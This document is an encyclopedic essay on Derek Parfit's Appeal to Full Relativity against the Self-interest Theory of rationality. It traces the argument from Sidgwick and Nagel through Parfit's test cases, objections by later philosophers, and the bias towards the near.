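# Parfit's Appeal to Full Relativity against the Self-interest Theory of Rationality

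## The question before Parfit, from Sidgwick to Nagel

The Appeal to Full Relativity is an argument that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against the Self-interest Theory, the old and widespread view that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself over his whole life. On this view, a person may favour himself over other people but may not favour the present over other times. Parfit argued that this combination is unstable, because if a reason can hold for one person and not for others, it can also hold for that person at one time and not at others.

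A "reason" here is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. It need not be the motive that explains what somebody did.

### Three theories about reasons

The Self-interest Theory, or S, also goes by the names of rational egoism and prudence. In Parfit's statement of it, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and acts irrationally if he does what he believes will be worse for him. That leaves open what "best for himself" means. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to the book, sorted the answers. On the hedonistic theory, what is best for someone is what would make his life happiest. On the desire-fulfilment theory it is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. The success theory is a narrower form of the desire-fulfilment theory that counts only his desires about his own life, so that he gains nothing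 when some wish of his about a distant stranger comes true. (Parfit also listed theories on which certain things are good for people whether or not they want them.)

Whether an act is in someone's interest can depend on which of these theories is true. Parfit imagined a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and who works so hard at them that she collapses and is depressed for a time. If hedonism is true, overworking is worse for her, but if the desire-fulfilment theory is true, it may be better for her even though it exhausts her.

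S requires temporal neutrality about the good, whatever the good turns out to be. According to Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, this means that an agent should attach no importance to the mere date of a benefit or harm within his life, and should care equally about all parts of that life. Neutrality therefore supports having unpleasant dental work now to prevent something worse later. A prudent person can still give less weight to a distant pleasure because it is less certain to arrive, or spend more in the years when the same money will bring him more happiness. In both cases, the date matters only because it is correlated with something else that matters.

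Neutralism extends the same impartiality to persons. It holds that reasons are the same for every agent and at every time, and that everyone's good counts equally. The best-known Neutralists are utilitarians, who think we should aim at the greatest total happiness. As Brink points out, they agree with the egoist about time and disagree only about persons. They can also recommend prudence, since the agent's own future is part of the general good. Neutralism and S therefore recommend the same thing when an act affects only the agent, and Parfit warned that such cases can make S seem more plausible than it is. S is better tested by cases in which an agent could gain by shifting a larger loss on to someone else.

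The third theory, the Present-aim Theory or P, is a family of views on which what a person has most reason to do depends on his aims when he acts. In the instrumental version, he should do whatever would best fulfil his present desires, a word Parfit used broadly to include projects and intentions. In the deliberative version, he should do whatever would best fulfil the desires he would have at that moment if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences.

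Neither version allows a desire to be irrational in itself. David Hume accepted this, and held that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than his own finger scratched is not going against reason. Parfit found this hard to accept. If the man still had this preference after thinking clearly, and he had a Doomsday Machine, the deliberative version would make it rational for him to use the machine.

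So Parfit preferred the critical version, CP. According to CP, some desires are intrinsically irrational and give no good reason for acting. Others may be rationally required, in which case a person has the corresponding reason even if he lacks the desire. Concern for people in need is one candidate. CP can even require a person to care equally about all parts of his life, as long as this concern need not be his dominant one. If Kate knows the facts and still most wants to write the better book, she has most reason to go on working, unless wanting good books that much is irrational.

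| Theory | Treatment of persons | Treatment of times |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralism | Neutral: everyone's good counts equally | Neutral: the date of a good makes no difference |
| Self-interest Theory (S) | Relative: the agent's own good counts | Neutral: all parts of his life count equally |
| Present-aim Theory (P) | Relative: the agent's own aims count | Relative: the aims he has when he acts count |

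In his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel adopted Parfit's terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" and defined them by the form of the reason. A reason is agent-neutral if one can state it in general terms without referring back to the person who has it. For example, the fact that an act would reduce the amount of wretchedness in the world is a reason for anyone. A reason is agent-relative if the statement must refer back to that person. For example, each person has an agent-relative reason to want what is in his own interest, so if something would help Jones and hurt Smith, Jones has reason to want it and Smith has reason to want it not to happen. Similarly, a time-relative reason can hold for an agent at one time without holding for him at other times.

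Parfit added that relative reasons need not be private or short-lived. On P, two people who share an aim share the reason, and an agent who keeps his aim keeps his reason, though nothing guarantees that a reason will be shared or will last. He also cautioned that a difference in opportunity does not make a reason relative. If two neighbours both want a fire put out but only one is standing by the hose, they have different things to do, and a Neutralist can accept that.

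### The Egoism of the Present

P is easy to confuse with a much worse theory that Parfit called the Egoism of the Present, on which one should care only about one's own well-being at the present moment. According to its hedonistic form, each of us has most reason to do whatever will most improve his present state of mind.

In Parfit's counterexample, a man in agony can press a button. If he endures the agony for one more minute, it will cease for ever. If he presses the button, it will stop at once but return within a few minutes and go on for another fifty years. Pressing the button improves his state of mind now, so the hedonistic Egoist of the Present has to recommend it and call it irrational for the man to be more concerned about the fifty years. Parfit thought this absurd, which seems right.

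P does not imply this. It refers to the agent's present desires, but those desires can be about any time, and most people in agony would very much want to avoid fifty more years of it. Parfit put the instrumental version of P at one end of a range, where any act could be rational given strange enough desires. He put the hedonistic Egoism of the Present at the other end, where one kind of act is always required and every other kind is irrational.

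For anyone who measures self-interest by the fulfilment of desires, the Egoism of the Present may coincide with the instrumental version of P after all. If it makes sense to speak of the interests of "me-now" as distinct from mine, one might say that what is best for me-now is whatever fulfils my present desires. On the instrumental version, a man whose one overriding wish was for instant relief would also have most reason to press the button. Parfit replied that we should accept the critical version, which can condemn that pattern of desire.

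### Sidgwick's challenge to the egoist

Parfit took the parallel between persons and times from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher who taught at Cambridge. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) called the egoist's principle the "axiom of Prudence" and the utilitarian's the "axiom of Rational Benevolence". He opposed neither. In the preface to the second edition, he told critics who had taken him for an opponent of egoism that he was no more convinced that it was reasonable to aim at general happiness than to aim at one's own.

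The passage that interested Parfit opens Sidgwick's chapter on the proof of utilitarianism. Sidgwick observed that people ask the utilitarian for a proof but seldom ask the egoist for one. He saw no reason for this difference from the point of view of abstract philosophy. If the utilitarian has to explain why I should give up my own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, the egoist has to answer a similar question: "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" Sidgwick also asked what reason I have to care more about my own future feelings than about other people's.

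Sidgwick then turned to Hume, who held that the permanent self is a fiction and a person is only a connected series of experiences. If Hume is right, Sidgwick asked, why should one part of the series be concerned with another part of the same series any more than with a different series? He dropped the question on the ground that, according to common sense, people do not need reasons for seeking their own interest.

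Parfit thought the passage unusually muddy for Sidgwick, and his diagnosis was that two arguments run together in it.

One argument against Prudence concerns personal identity. The egoist who refuses to make sacrifices for others can appeal to the deep difference between one person and another, since each of us has his own life to lead. A critic who follows Hume denies that the unity of a life goes deep enough to support this appeal. The egoist's challenge and the critic's cannot both be sound, because they rest on opposite views of what a person is. Sidgwick's rejection of Hume's view would explain why he never developed the challenge to Prudence. Parfit developed such an argument in a later part of his book.

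The other argument does not depend on a theory of personal identity. Someone who asks the first of Sidgwick's questions refuses to be impartial between people, and gives a special place to the person he calls "I". Someone who asks the second refuses to be impartial between times, and gives a special place to the time he calls "now". If the egoist may ask the first question, it is not obvious how he can dismiss the second. Parfit's Appeal to Full Relativity developed from this argument.

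Sidgwick himself was firmly committed to temporal neutrality; Brink quotes his line, "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Parfit guessed that Sidgwick did not see where the analogy led because hedonism misled him. A hedonistic egoist believes that he should aim for his own greatest happiness. Adding "now" in the obvious way turns this into the belief that he should aim now for his greatest happiness now, which is the theory that recommends pressing the button. Sidgwick may have given up the analogy because of that result, without considering that its proper outcome might be P. This is conjecture; the only ground Sidgwick himself stated was the verdict of common sense.

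Sidgwick also appealed to common sense in the book's last chapter, some eighty pages later, writing that it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". He held that each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in a way that they are not concerned with the quality of anyone else's. He did not see how to prove that the distinction between individuals should not be fundamental in settling what it is ultimately rational for an individual to aim at. Later defenders of S have relied on this remark.

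Sidgwick did think that one kind of egoist was open to argument. If an egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, one can reply that, from that point of view, it is no more important than the equal happiness of anyone else. But an egoist can instead hold only that his own happiness is the ultimate end for him. Sidgwick saw no way to prove this egoist wrong, and thought the utilitarian could only show him that helping others would promote his own happiness.

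### Nagel's argument from prudence to altruism

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to block this retreat by using the likeness between times and persons. He discussed prudence in the book's second part and altruism in its third because he wanted to establish first how a person's future interests can give him reasons now, and then to show that other people's interests give him reasons in much the same way.

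Nagel held that prudence does not require a present desire about the future. I have reason to provide for next year whether or not I now desire that next year go well. If there will be a reason for me to have something, there is already a reason for me to promote it, because reasons are timeless. Someone who recognised only dated reasons, each in force only at its own time, would have no reason today to prepare for what he knows he will need tomorrow, and no reason tomorrow to regret having failed to prepare. Nagel thought that such a person would be cut off from the other stages of his own life, and would be failing to treat the present as one time among others that are equally real.

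The argument about persons is parallel, and *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard 1993) reconstructs it clearly. Nagel at this stage called agent-relative reasons "subjective" and agent-neutral ones "objective". "There is a reason for any agent to promote her own happiness" is subjective, because it gives you a reason to promote your happiness but not mine. "There is a reason for any agent to promote any person's happiness" is objective. Nagel wanted to show that anyone who accepts a subjective reason must accept a matching objective one.

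I can think of myself impersonally, as simply one person among others who are equally real. When I do so, the considerations that move me still seem to be reasons. I can test this by imagining that I am tormenting a stranger and then reversing the roles. I would resent being the victim, not merely dislike it, and my resentment would include the thought that my tormentor has a reason to stop, namely that I do not like what he is doing. But to him I am just some person or other, so I must think my reasons have force simply because they are a person's reasons. If mine have force for that reason, so do everyone else's. Thomas says in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* that someone who refuses to let moral considerations move him implicitly endorses a form of solipsism, in which he is the only conscious being in the world.

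If both stages succeed, Neutralism wins, because the stage about time defeats P and the stage about persons defeats S. But the second stage relies heavily on resentment. A determined egoist could admit that he would feel resentment but deny that it is evidence about his tormentor's reasons, much as one can fear a spider that one knows to be harmless. He can accept that other people are real and suffer, and deny only that their suffering gives him a reason. Rachels (2002) examined several arguments, all expressed to some extent in Nagel's work, that my reason to end my pain is a reason for all agents. Rachels concluded that all but one of them fail utterly, and thought Sidgwick was right that egoism is resilient.

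Korsgaard shows that Nagel gradually retreated from his original position. In a postscript to the book, he conceded that his argument proves less than he had claimed. He still held that every subjective reason has a corresponding objective one, but he allowed that the subjective reason may keep some independent force, so that I might have a stronger reason than you do to pursue my happiness.

By the lectures of 1979 Nagel had given up the general correspondence as well, though he kept it for pain. If I have a bad headache, he said, anyone has a reason to want it to stop, and it would be crazy for a burn patient to ask how his groaning neighbour's pain could give him any reason to want the man to have an analgesic. But if I badly want to become a first-rate pianist, my reason to practise may be just as strong as my reason to get rid of the headache, and yet other people have very little reason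 to care whether I practise. Roughly, the headache is bad whatever anyone's values are, whereas the piano matters because I have made it matter by taking up the ambition. Others can understand my reason from outside without having to share it.

That concession gives the egoist back what he most needs against the Neutralist, a reason that holds for one person and not for everybody. It also brings back Sidgwick's second question. Nagel traced the pianist's reason to "the perspective of a particular life and its aims", but a person can lose an aim during their life. If other people have no reason to help me practise because they do not share my ambition, we can ask what reason I have when I do not share it either.

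## Parfit's argument of 1984

Before using the likeness between persons and times, Parfit made a simpler objection to S, which he called his First Argument. The likeness comes in when a defender of S replies to this objection.

### The First Argument

Parfit tested the Self-interest Theory (S) on cases in which it conflicts with both of its rivals. In these cases, an agent who knows the facts and is thinking clearly most wants to do something that will help others but be worse for himself. According to S, this act is irrational, and he must act on the bias in his own favour, however bad this is for others and even if he has a stronger desire.

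CP allows that some desires are rationally required, so it will coincide with S if we add that everyone must care about his own interests and that it is irrational to care as much about anything else. S thus assumes that the bias in one's own favour is, in Parfit's phrase, "supremely rational". In the First Argument, Parfit denied this, claiming that at least one other desire is no less rational, namely the desire to do what is in other people's interests when this is admirable or a duty.

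Parfit's example is My Heroic Death. I choose to die painfully to save several other people. Had I let them die, I would have felt no lasting remorse, and the rest of my life would have been well worth living. Parfit included these details to rule out the reply that the sacrifice was in my interest. I care about my own survival, but I care more about theirs. The self-interest theory implies that I act irrationally, but Parfit thought that I do not.

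Parfit found little force in the objection that S is a theory about acts and need not rank desires at all. Suppose that my desire to save the others is no less rational than my desire to live, and that saving them is what I most want, all things considered. It is then hard to see how acting on that desire could be irrational.

Parfit held that many desires for achievement are also no less rational than the bias in one's own favour. A composer, for example, may want above all to write a masterpiece, and a scientist to make some fundamental discovery. Not every desire for achievement qualifies, since it may be irrational to want to hold the record for the longest time spent in a cave.

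A defender of S can try to account for such cases by changing his view of self-interest. If he gives up hedonism for the desire-fulfilment theory, he can say that Kate's exhausting work on her books may be in her interest. If that theory fails in some case because an ambition does not last and leaves the person's later desires less fulfilled, he can adopt a theory on which achievement is good for people whether or not they want it. Parfit replied that on any plausible theory of that kind, other things are also good for people, such as love, children and the awareness of beauty, and a man may have to give up most of them for his work. No further change in the theory of self-interest will help with such a case. Chappell similarly argues in *Parfit's Ethics* that even if a cause counts among my interests, I can reasonably care about it out of proportion to what it adds to my well-being.

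Parfit admitted that the First Argument is not decisive, since he could not prove that the bias in one's own favour is not supremely rational. Adams, who was convinced by the argument, reports in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989) that Parfit later said it "hardly deserves the name" of argument. It appeals to our judgement about cases. Chappell thinks this judgement gives us good grounds to reject S unless S has extremely compelling theoretical support.

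### Two replies for the Self-interest Theory

A defender of S can insist that the bias in one's own favour is supremely rational and that the hero is making a mistake. Parfit could only respond by asking us to think again about the hero and the composer.

The other reply gives S some theoretical support. It replaces the claim about supreme rationality with the principle that a reason's force extends over time, which Nagel had used to defend prudence in 1970. Parfit stated the reply for someone who accepts the desire-fulfilment theory, because that makes it simplest. According to the reply, if your later desires will give you reasons, you have those reasons already. So you have most reason to do what will best fulfil all your desires throughout your life, and P is wrong to count only your present ones. The Appeal to Full Relativity is Parfit's answer to this reply.

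### The three claims

The Appeal consists of three claims that Parfit put into the mouth of a defender of P.

(P1) is the most modest. If a reason can hold for one agent but not for others, it can also hold for him at one time but not at other times.

(P2) replaces "can" with "must". According to (P2), reasons have to be fully relative, so we should reject any view on which they are relative to agents but neutral between times. Read literally, (P2) would also rule out Neutralism. But Parfit went on to count agent-neutral morality among the tenable theories, so he must have meant that reasons have to be fully relative if they are relative at all.

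(P3) turns this into a test that compares a claim containing "I" but not "now" with a second claim that differs only by adding "now". If the two conflict, we must reject the claim without "now". If they do not conflict, we may accept or reject the claim without "now", but if we accept it we must also accept the second claim.

The test treats "I" and "now" alike because the two words work in the same way, though Parfit did not think that a time is much like a person. "I" picks out a person from that person's own position, just as "now" picks out a time from within that time. Anyone deciding what to do needs both, because the question is "What shall I do now?"

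"Here" works in the same way. If someone tells me how he escaped from a less hostile place, I may protest that I need to know what to do here. But I can be in only one place at a time, so fixing the person and the time also fixes the place. Parfit added in a note that this could change if a person's mind were divided, since I might then have to ask what I am to do now in this half of my mind.

### The test applied

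Parfit applied the test to several pairs of claims. Paraphrased, the main ones are these.

| Claim without "now" | Twin with "now" | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| (S9) I have most reason to do what will best fulfil the desires of my whole life. | (P4) I have most reason now to do what will best fulfil my present desires. | They conflict, so (S9) has to go. |
| (S10) I can rationally ignore desires that are not mine. | (P5) I can now rationally ignore desires that are not mine now. | No conflict. Anyone who accepts (S10) must accept (P5). |
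| (P7) It is not irrational to care more about what happens to oneself. | (P8) It is not irrational to care more about what is happening to oneself now. | No conflict. Anyone who accepts (P7) must accept (P8). |
| (P9) I am not irrational merely because I do not put the impartially best outcome first. I may care more about myself, the people I love or my own causes. | (P10) I am not irrational merely because I do not put my self-interest first. I may care more now about the people I love now or my present causes. | No conflict. Anyone who accepts (P9) must accept (P10). |

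(S9) is S itself for someone who accepts the desire-fulfilment theory, and the instrumental version of P implies (P4). This pair adds little to (P2). When the two claims conflict, one could just as well keep (S9) and reject (P4). Only a person who already believes that reasons must be fully relative will accept a rule of always rejecting the claim without "now".

(S10) and (P5) raise a further problem for S. Without (S10), a defender of S cannot answer the Neutralist who asks him to count everyone's desires. But (P5) allows him to ignore the desires he will have next year, which S forbids. So he has to explain why it matters who has a desire but not when they have it.

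In (P7) and (P8), Parfit defended two common biases. I may know that somebody has to do a ghastly job and still wish that it were not me. I may know that my tooth has to be drilled and still wish that the dentist were not drilling it now. Parfit thought that similar grounds support both attitudes. I am more directly related to my own feelings than to other people's, and I am now more directly related to what I feel now than to what I felt last year. (P7) is also the part of S that he found plausible. He thought that the mistake in S is to infer, from the claim that the bias in one's own favour is not irrational, that this bias must always be dominant.

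(P10) is a central claim of P, and it contradicts S. It does not require anyone to favour the present in his concern for himself. I could care equally about all parts of my own life and of the lives of the people I love, and still care more now about the people I love now. Parfit also excluded foolish aims. He thought it was not irrational in the nineteenth century to work for Esperanto as the world's common language, though it may be irrational now that English is so dominant.

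But (P10) differs from (P9) by more than the added "now". (P9) denies that the impartially best outcome must come first, whereas (P10) denies this of the agent's own interests. An egoist could accept that people may put their friends before the general good and still insist that they should put themselves before their friends. When Parfit asked whether we can reject (P10), he again claimed that the desires of the composers and scientists are no less rational than self-interest, so this pair depends on the First Argument.

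### The attack from both sides

The following example is not Parfit's own. A woman has enough money for only one of three things. She could support an orchestra, which she now wants to do with a strength of 10. She could buy a house, which she does not want now but will want in ten years with a strength of 15. Or she could pay for the medical treatment of a stranger, who wants it with a strength of 20. Suppose we can compare these strengths, and that she now has no desire to provide for her later self or for strangers.

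The instrumental version of P counts only the 10, so she should support the orchestra. S counts the 10 and the 15, so she should buy the house. Neutralism counts all three and favours the treatment.

S needs a ground for counting the 15 that is not also a ground for counting the 20. If its defender says that a desire is no weaker for coming later, the Neutralist can reply that the same is true of a desire that belongs to someone else. If he says that the stranger's desire gives her no reason because it is not hers, the defender of P can reply that the desire for a house gives her no reason now because she does not have that desire now. Chappell makes the same point about pain. Pain matters because of how it feels, and that does not depend on when it is felt or who feels it.

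Parfit presented this as an exchange between three people. The English utilitarian philosopher Hastings Rashdall had asked how it can be reasonable to take the point of view of the part once one knows that the whole exists. The defender of S replies that he is not the whole, and that he is asking what it is rational for him to do. The defender of P then points out that the defender of S is also asking what it is rational for him to do now. Here Parfit quoted Bernard Williams: "The correct perspective on one's life is from now."

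Parfit saw the same pattern in another objection to P. Someone who always acts on present desires may have reason today to do what they will have reason to undo tomorrow. Over the years, they may be less successful in fulfilling even the desires they have at each time than if they had tried to serve all their desires together. But if everyone in a community follows S, each may likewise do worse, even in self-interested terms, than if all had followed some version of morality. A defender of S will reply that S is a theory for individuals, not a code for groups, and a defender of P can similarly reply that P is a theory for an agent at a time, not a plan for a whole life. If the objection is good, it also counts against S and supports Neutralism; otherwise, P survives it.

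### From "can" to "must"

(P1) is enough to answer the reply that a reason's force extends over time. That reply holds only if every reason keeps its force, so a single exception would refute it. Parfit looked for exceptions among desires that people lose and values that they come to reject. But a defender of S could admit some exceptions and still hold that a person's reasons to promote his own good do not come and go. Parfit needs (P2) to rule out this position.

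The likeness between the two words shows that we can ask about times the question that the egoist asks about persons. But the answers might be different, so the likeness is not enough to establish Parfit's conclusion.

Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, an Oxford thesis that Parfit supervised, offered a direct defence of S. A defender of S can say that it treats persons and times differently because they differ in what they contribute to our reasons. My aims need not give you reasons, because we are different people, but my later aims count equally with my present ones, because I shall still be the same person in ten years. The woman can count the 15 and ignore the 20 because she is the one who will want the house.

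A reader made the same objection in the comments on *Incompletely Relative Rationality* (2005), a blog post by Chappell: "I will be my future self, given time. I won't ever be you." Chappell replied that this only restates the distinction between different times and different people, without showing that the difference between people matters more. Another reader suggested that it matters more because I control only my own actions. Chappell answered that at present I control only my present actions.

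These replies show that defenders of S have not justified its asymmetry. They do not show that the asymmetry is mistaken, since defenders of P who say that dates matter have not justified that claim either. Sauchelli explains in *Introduction to the Collection* that this part of Parfit's book is meant to be compatible with different theories of personal identity. So Parfit could not yet reply, as he could later in the book, that being the same person is less important than we think.

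He appealed instead to belief. Two people can rationally hold contradictory beliefs, and so can one person at different times. He is irrational only if he holds them at the same time. The same is true of preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Three people can each have one of these preferences without being irrational, and one person can have them on three different days. Parfit concluded that, where rationality is concerned, a person's relation to himself at other times is relevantly like his relation to other people.

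Hooker thought that the argument depends heavily on this analogy. He first suggested that action might differ from belief, but admitted that he could not find a relevant difference. He put more weight on Parfit's own distinction between what it is rational to do given one's beliefs and what one really has most reason to do. The examples about belief are about consistency, so they concern what is rational from the believer's standpoint, but the dispute between S and P is about what we really have most reason to do. This seems a serious difficulty. If I believe on Monday that a bridge is safe and on Tuesday that it is not, I may be rational on both days, but the safety of the bridge does not depend on the day. The analogy leaves open that what we really have most reason to do does not depend on the time either.

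### Why morality passes the test

Parfit concluded that only morality and P are tenable, because only they treat "I" and "now" alike. An agent-neutral morality clearly does this, since it gives neither a special place. It is less obvious that the morality most people accept does so, because it requires me to give special weight to my own children. That requirement contains "my" but not "now", so it looks incompletely relative in the same way as S.

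Parfit's answer was that "now" would add nothing here, because my children are necessarily my children whenever they exist. Where a relation can end, the principles of ordinary morality do include the time. A doctor has special obligations to the people who are now his patients, but not to former patients whom another doctor is now treating.

A defender of S might ask for the same exemption. I cannot exist at any time without being myself, so perhaps "my own good", like "my children", does not need "now". A defender who measures self-interest by the fulfilment of desires would find this exemption harder to claim, because people lose desires and acquire new ones. The test therefore seems hardest to meet for the desire-fulfilment form of S, which Parfit assumed when he set out the reply about time.

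### Parfit's verdict

Parfit thought his arguments justify one of two conclusions. The weaker is that S and P draw, so that when they conflict it is rational to follow either. He argued that even this would defeat S in practice. We naturally tend to do what will best achieve our present aims, but believing that this is irrational might lead us to follow S instead. If S and P draw, we no longer have that belief, and most of us will follow P.

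Parfit accepted the bolder conclusion, that we should reject S altogether. He knew that this might seem rash, since by his account most people had believed S for more than two thousand years. He explained its long success partly by religion. Most of these people expected an afterlife or reincarnation in which wrongdoers would suffer for what they had done, so they thought that morality and self-interest never really conflict. He also thought that S contains a plausible claim, that we should care equally about all parts of our own lives, and CP can include that claim. Chappell says that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject S, and credits arguments like these.

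Parfit also observed that every possible theory about rationality can be restated as a version of CP. If we add to CP that no desire is either irrational or rationally required, we get the instrumental version of P. If we add that it is irrational to care about anything as much as about morality, it is always irrational to do what we believe to be wrong. Parfit counted this flexibility as a strength, though it may seem to make CP empty, because restating a theory in this way shows what it assumes. Because S can also be restated this way, a person who accepts CP has to give up S only if he agrees that some other desire is no less rational than the bias in his own favour.

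## Changing aims and time preference

Parfit found the temporal neutrality of the Self-interest Theory (S) plausible, but he doubted that a defender of S could hold to it consistently. He tested it first on desires that people have lost or will acquire, and then on pains at different distances from the present.

### Desires that have lapsed

Parfit described a man who works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for its preservation. Throughout that time, his strongest desires are for the city to survive and to have helped save it. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. Parfit asked whether the man still has a reason to pay into the fund.

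The instrumental version of P implies that the man has no reason to keep paying, because the payments no longer serve anything he wants. But under S, if self-interest consists in the fulfilment of desires, his interests depend on the desires of his whole life. If dates make no difference, the desires he had during those fifty years count too. He may have only a few years left, so if a strong desire counts for more the longer it lasts, his old desires may outweigh everything he wants now or will ever want. S would then imply that it is irrational for him to stop paying, even though he does not want to continue and never will again.

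A defender of S can set aside some lapsed desires. Someone who plans to swim when the moon comes up may want to do so only if he still feels like it then, and Parfit agreed that such a desire gives him no reason to swim once it has gone. Many desires for things we expect to enjoy are conditional in this way. But a traveller who hears a stranger on a train describe her ambitions may strongly want her to succeed, even though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade. His desire does not depend on his continuing to care. The same is true of the man in the Venice case if, when his enthusiasm was strongest, he wanted the city saved whether or not he went on caring.

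The defender can also say that the man changed his mind about what is worth caring about, and that people may ignore desires that rest on judgements they now reject. Parfit thought this plausible, but people also lose desires without any such change of mind. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet. He later lost this desire without deciding that poetry mattered less. If S is fully neutral about time, it implies that he still had a strong reason to write poems, which is hard to believe.

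### Values one expects to hold

The appeal to changes of mind causes more trouble when the change is in the future. Nagel described a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but who expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Even if he is convinced that these later values are worthless, S requires him to give them the same weight as his present ones, so it may be irrational under S for him to sign a petition that would embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. He can allow for the chance that he will not change, but he cannot discount the later values merely because he despises them.

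Parfit thought that this was clearly irrational and perhaps impossible, since the young man would have to give equal weight to values he believes justified and values he believes contemptible. He might say that his present values are valid at all times, so his reasons are not really tied to the present. Parfit replied that he can only act on the values he now believes to be valid, which is what P requires. Expecting to grow wiser does not support S either, because if he believed that some particular later view would be better justified, he would in effect already hold it.

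Parfit took seriously the worry that it may be arrogant to assume that I am more likely to be right now than at other times. But it is no less arrogant to assume that I am more likely to be right than other people. If we apply this doubt consistently, it leads to Neutralism, because it favours giving equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as I am.

The young man's case less clearly refutes S as a theory of what we have most reason to do. Parfit said that his discussion of values was about what it is rational for someone to do given his beliefs, and Hooker's objection to the analogy with belief rests on the same distinction. If the young man is right to despise his later values, he has good reason to ignore them, but only because they are bad values, no matter when he holds them. If he is wrong, ignoring them may be rational given his beliefs but still a mistake.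 The poet's case avoids this weakness because his beliefs about poetry stay the same.

Defenders of S can therefore count lapsed desires, and accept that Parfit had a strong reason to write poems. Or they can let people ignore past desires, but they would then have to give up the claim that the date of a desire never matters, and also the claim that every reason keeps its force over time, which they had used against P. And if a person may ignore what he used to want because he does not want it now, he can ask why he must provide for what he does not want yet. Defenders might answer that an unfulfilled future desire will disappoint him, whereas an unfulfilled past desire will not. But then disappointment is what matters, whereas on the desire-fulfilment theory an unfulfilled desire is bad for someone even if he never finds out that it was unfulfilled.

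### The bias towards the near

A hedonist avoids these problems, because nobody can now improve his past experiences. Parfit therefore turned to pleasures and pains, where many people find S most compelling, and to the bias towards the near, the attitude that defenders of S most like to condemn. Someone with this bias cares more about the nearer future simply because it is nearer.

Hume noticed that when he thought about what to do in a year, he always resolved to prefer the greater good, but as the time approached he felt a new inclination towards whatever was close at hand. Parfit explained such reversals by a discount rate that is steeper for the near future than for the distant future. He drew the effect as two crossing curves, one for a smaller reward in May and one for a greater reward in June.

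In this illustration, the reward in May is worth 50 and the reward in June is worth 80. On the steeper-when-near pattern, a person's concern for a reward is its value divided by one plus the number of months until it arrives. On the constant pattern, his concern falls by 30% with each month of delay.

| Judged from | Steeper when near: May reward | Steeper when near: June reward | Constant 30%: May reward | Constant 30%: June reward |
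|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 16.7 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 27.4 |
| April | 25.0 | 26.7 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| May, as the smaller reward arrives | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |

If he discounts more steeply when rewards are near, he prefers the June reward until about three weeks before the May reward is due, and then he switches. If he discounts at a constant rate, he always prefers the June reward, because it is always worth 12% more to him than the May reward. But he is still not temporally neutral. At a constant rate of 40% a month, he would prefer the smaller reward at every date, and because he never changed his mind, he might not notice that he was discounting at all. So defenders of S cannot base their case against this bias on the reversals. They have to argue that choosing less over more because it comes sooner is a mistake even for someone who does so consistently.

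From Plato onwards, many writers have attributed the bias to a failure of imagination that makes distant pains seem smaller. Parfit accepted that this is often part of the explanation but doubted that it is always the whole of it. He imagined a volunteer who pictures a certain pain and a certain pleasure as vividly as he can before knowing when either would occur. If the volunteer then learned that the pain would be immediate and the pleasure a year away, he would rather have neither. If the timing were reversed, he might well accept both, although he had imagined them equally vividly. This is a guess about how people would react, but Parfit's argument needs only one possible person who has the bias while knowing the facts and thinking clearly. He called this person Proximus.

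### The exchange with Proximus

Proximus often puts off a pain although he knows that this will make it worse, and he does not regret this bias towards the near. The obvious criticism is that a pain is no less painful because it is further in the future. Parfit called this argument excellent and by far the best objection to the bias. But a defender of S cannot use it, because he cares less about a pain if somebody else will feel it, even though that does not make it less painful.

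A defender of the Self-interest Theory may object that his own future pain will hurt him, whereas another person's pain will not. In Parfit's view, this objection combines two facts about the future pain. It will be no less painful, which is equally true of a stranger's pain, and it will be no less his. The second fact shows that a difference in time is not a difference between persons, but it does not show that only the difference between persons can matter.

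Warning Proximus that he will regret his choice does not help either. When the postponed pain arrives, he will wish he had not had the bias long ago, but he will still be glad of the bias he has at that time. Similarly, a self-interested person regrets other people's selfishness when he suffers from it, but does not regret his own. Proximus also admits that, considered impartially, his future regrets will outweigh his future gladness. But he cares more about the gladness because it will come sooner, and a defender of S who insists on impartiality will have to be impartial between people as well.

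Parfit did not claim to have shown that Proximus is rational. He granted some force to the reply that every later time will at some point be "now" for Proximus, whereas other people will never be "me" for the egoist. The dispute over time preference can damage S, but showing that Proximus is irrational would not establish S, because the critical version of the Present-aim Theory (CP) can also imply that he is irrational. CP can require the same temporal neutrality as S while allowing us to care even more about something else.

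### Pain that is over

*Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* reports that, until fairly recently, the more or less orthodox view among philosophers was that near-bias and future-bias differ in normative status. Parfit's case My Past or Future Operations makes this difference hard to maintain under S. A patient wakes in a hospital where surgeons perform a safe but agonising operation without anaesthetic and then make patients forget it. The nurse knows that the patient either had ten hours of surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today, but cannot remember which. Most people in this position would hope that they had the ten hours yesterday, even though their lives would then contain far more pain.

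The example includes forgetting to make the comparison fair, since I cannot remember a future pain either. In a second version, I remember being in pain yesterday but not for how long. Either I suffered for five hours and it is over, or I suffered for two hours and have another hour to come. Again, most of us would prefer to have suffered for five hours. If this bias towards the future is not irrational, it can matter when a pain occurs, and defenders of S need some other objection to Proximus.

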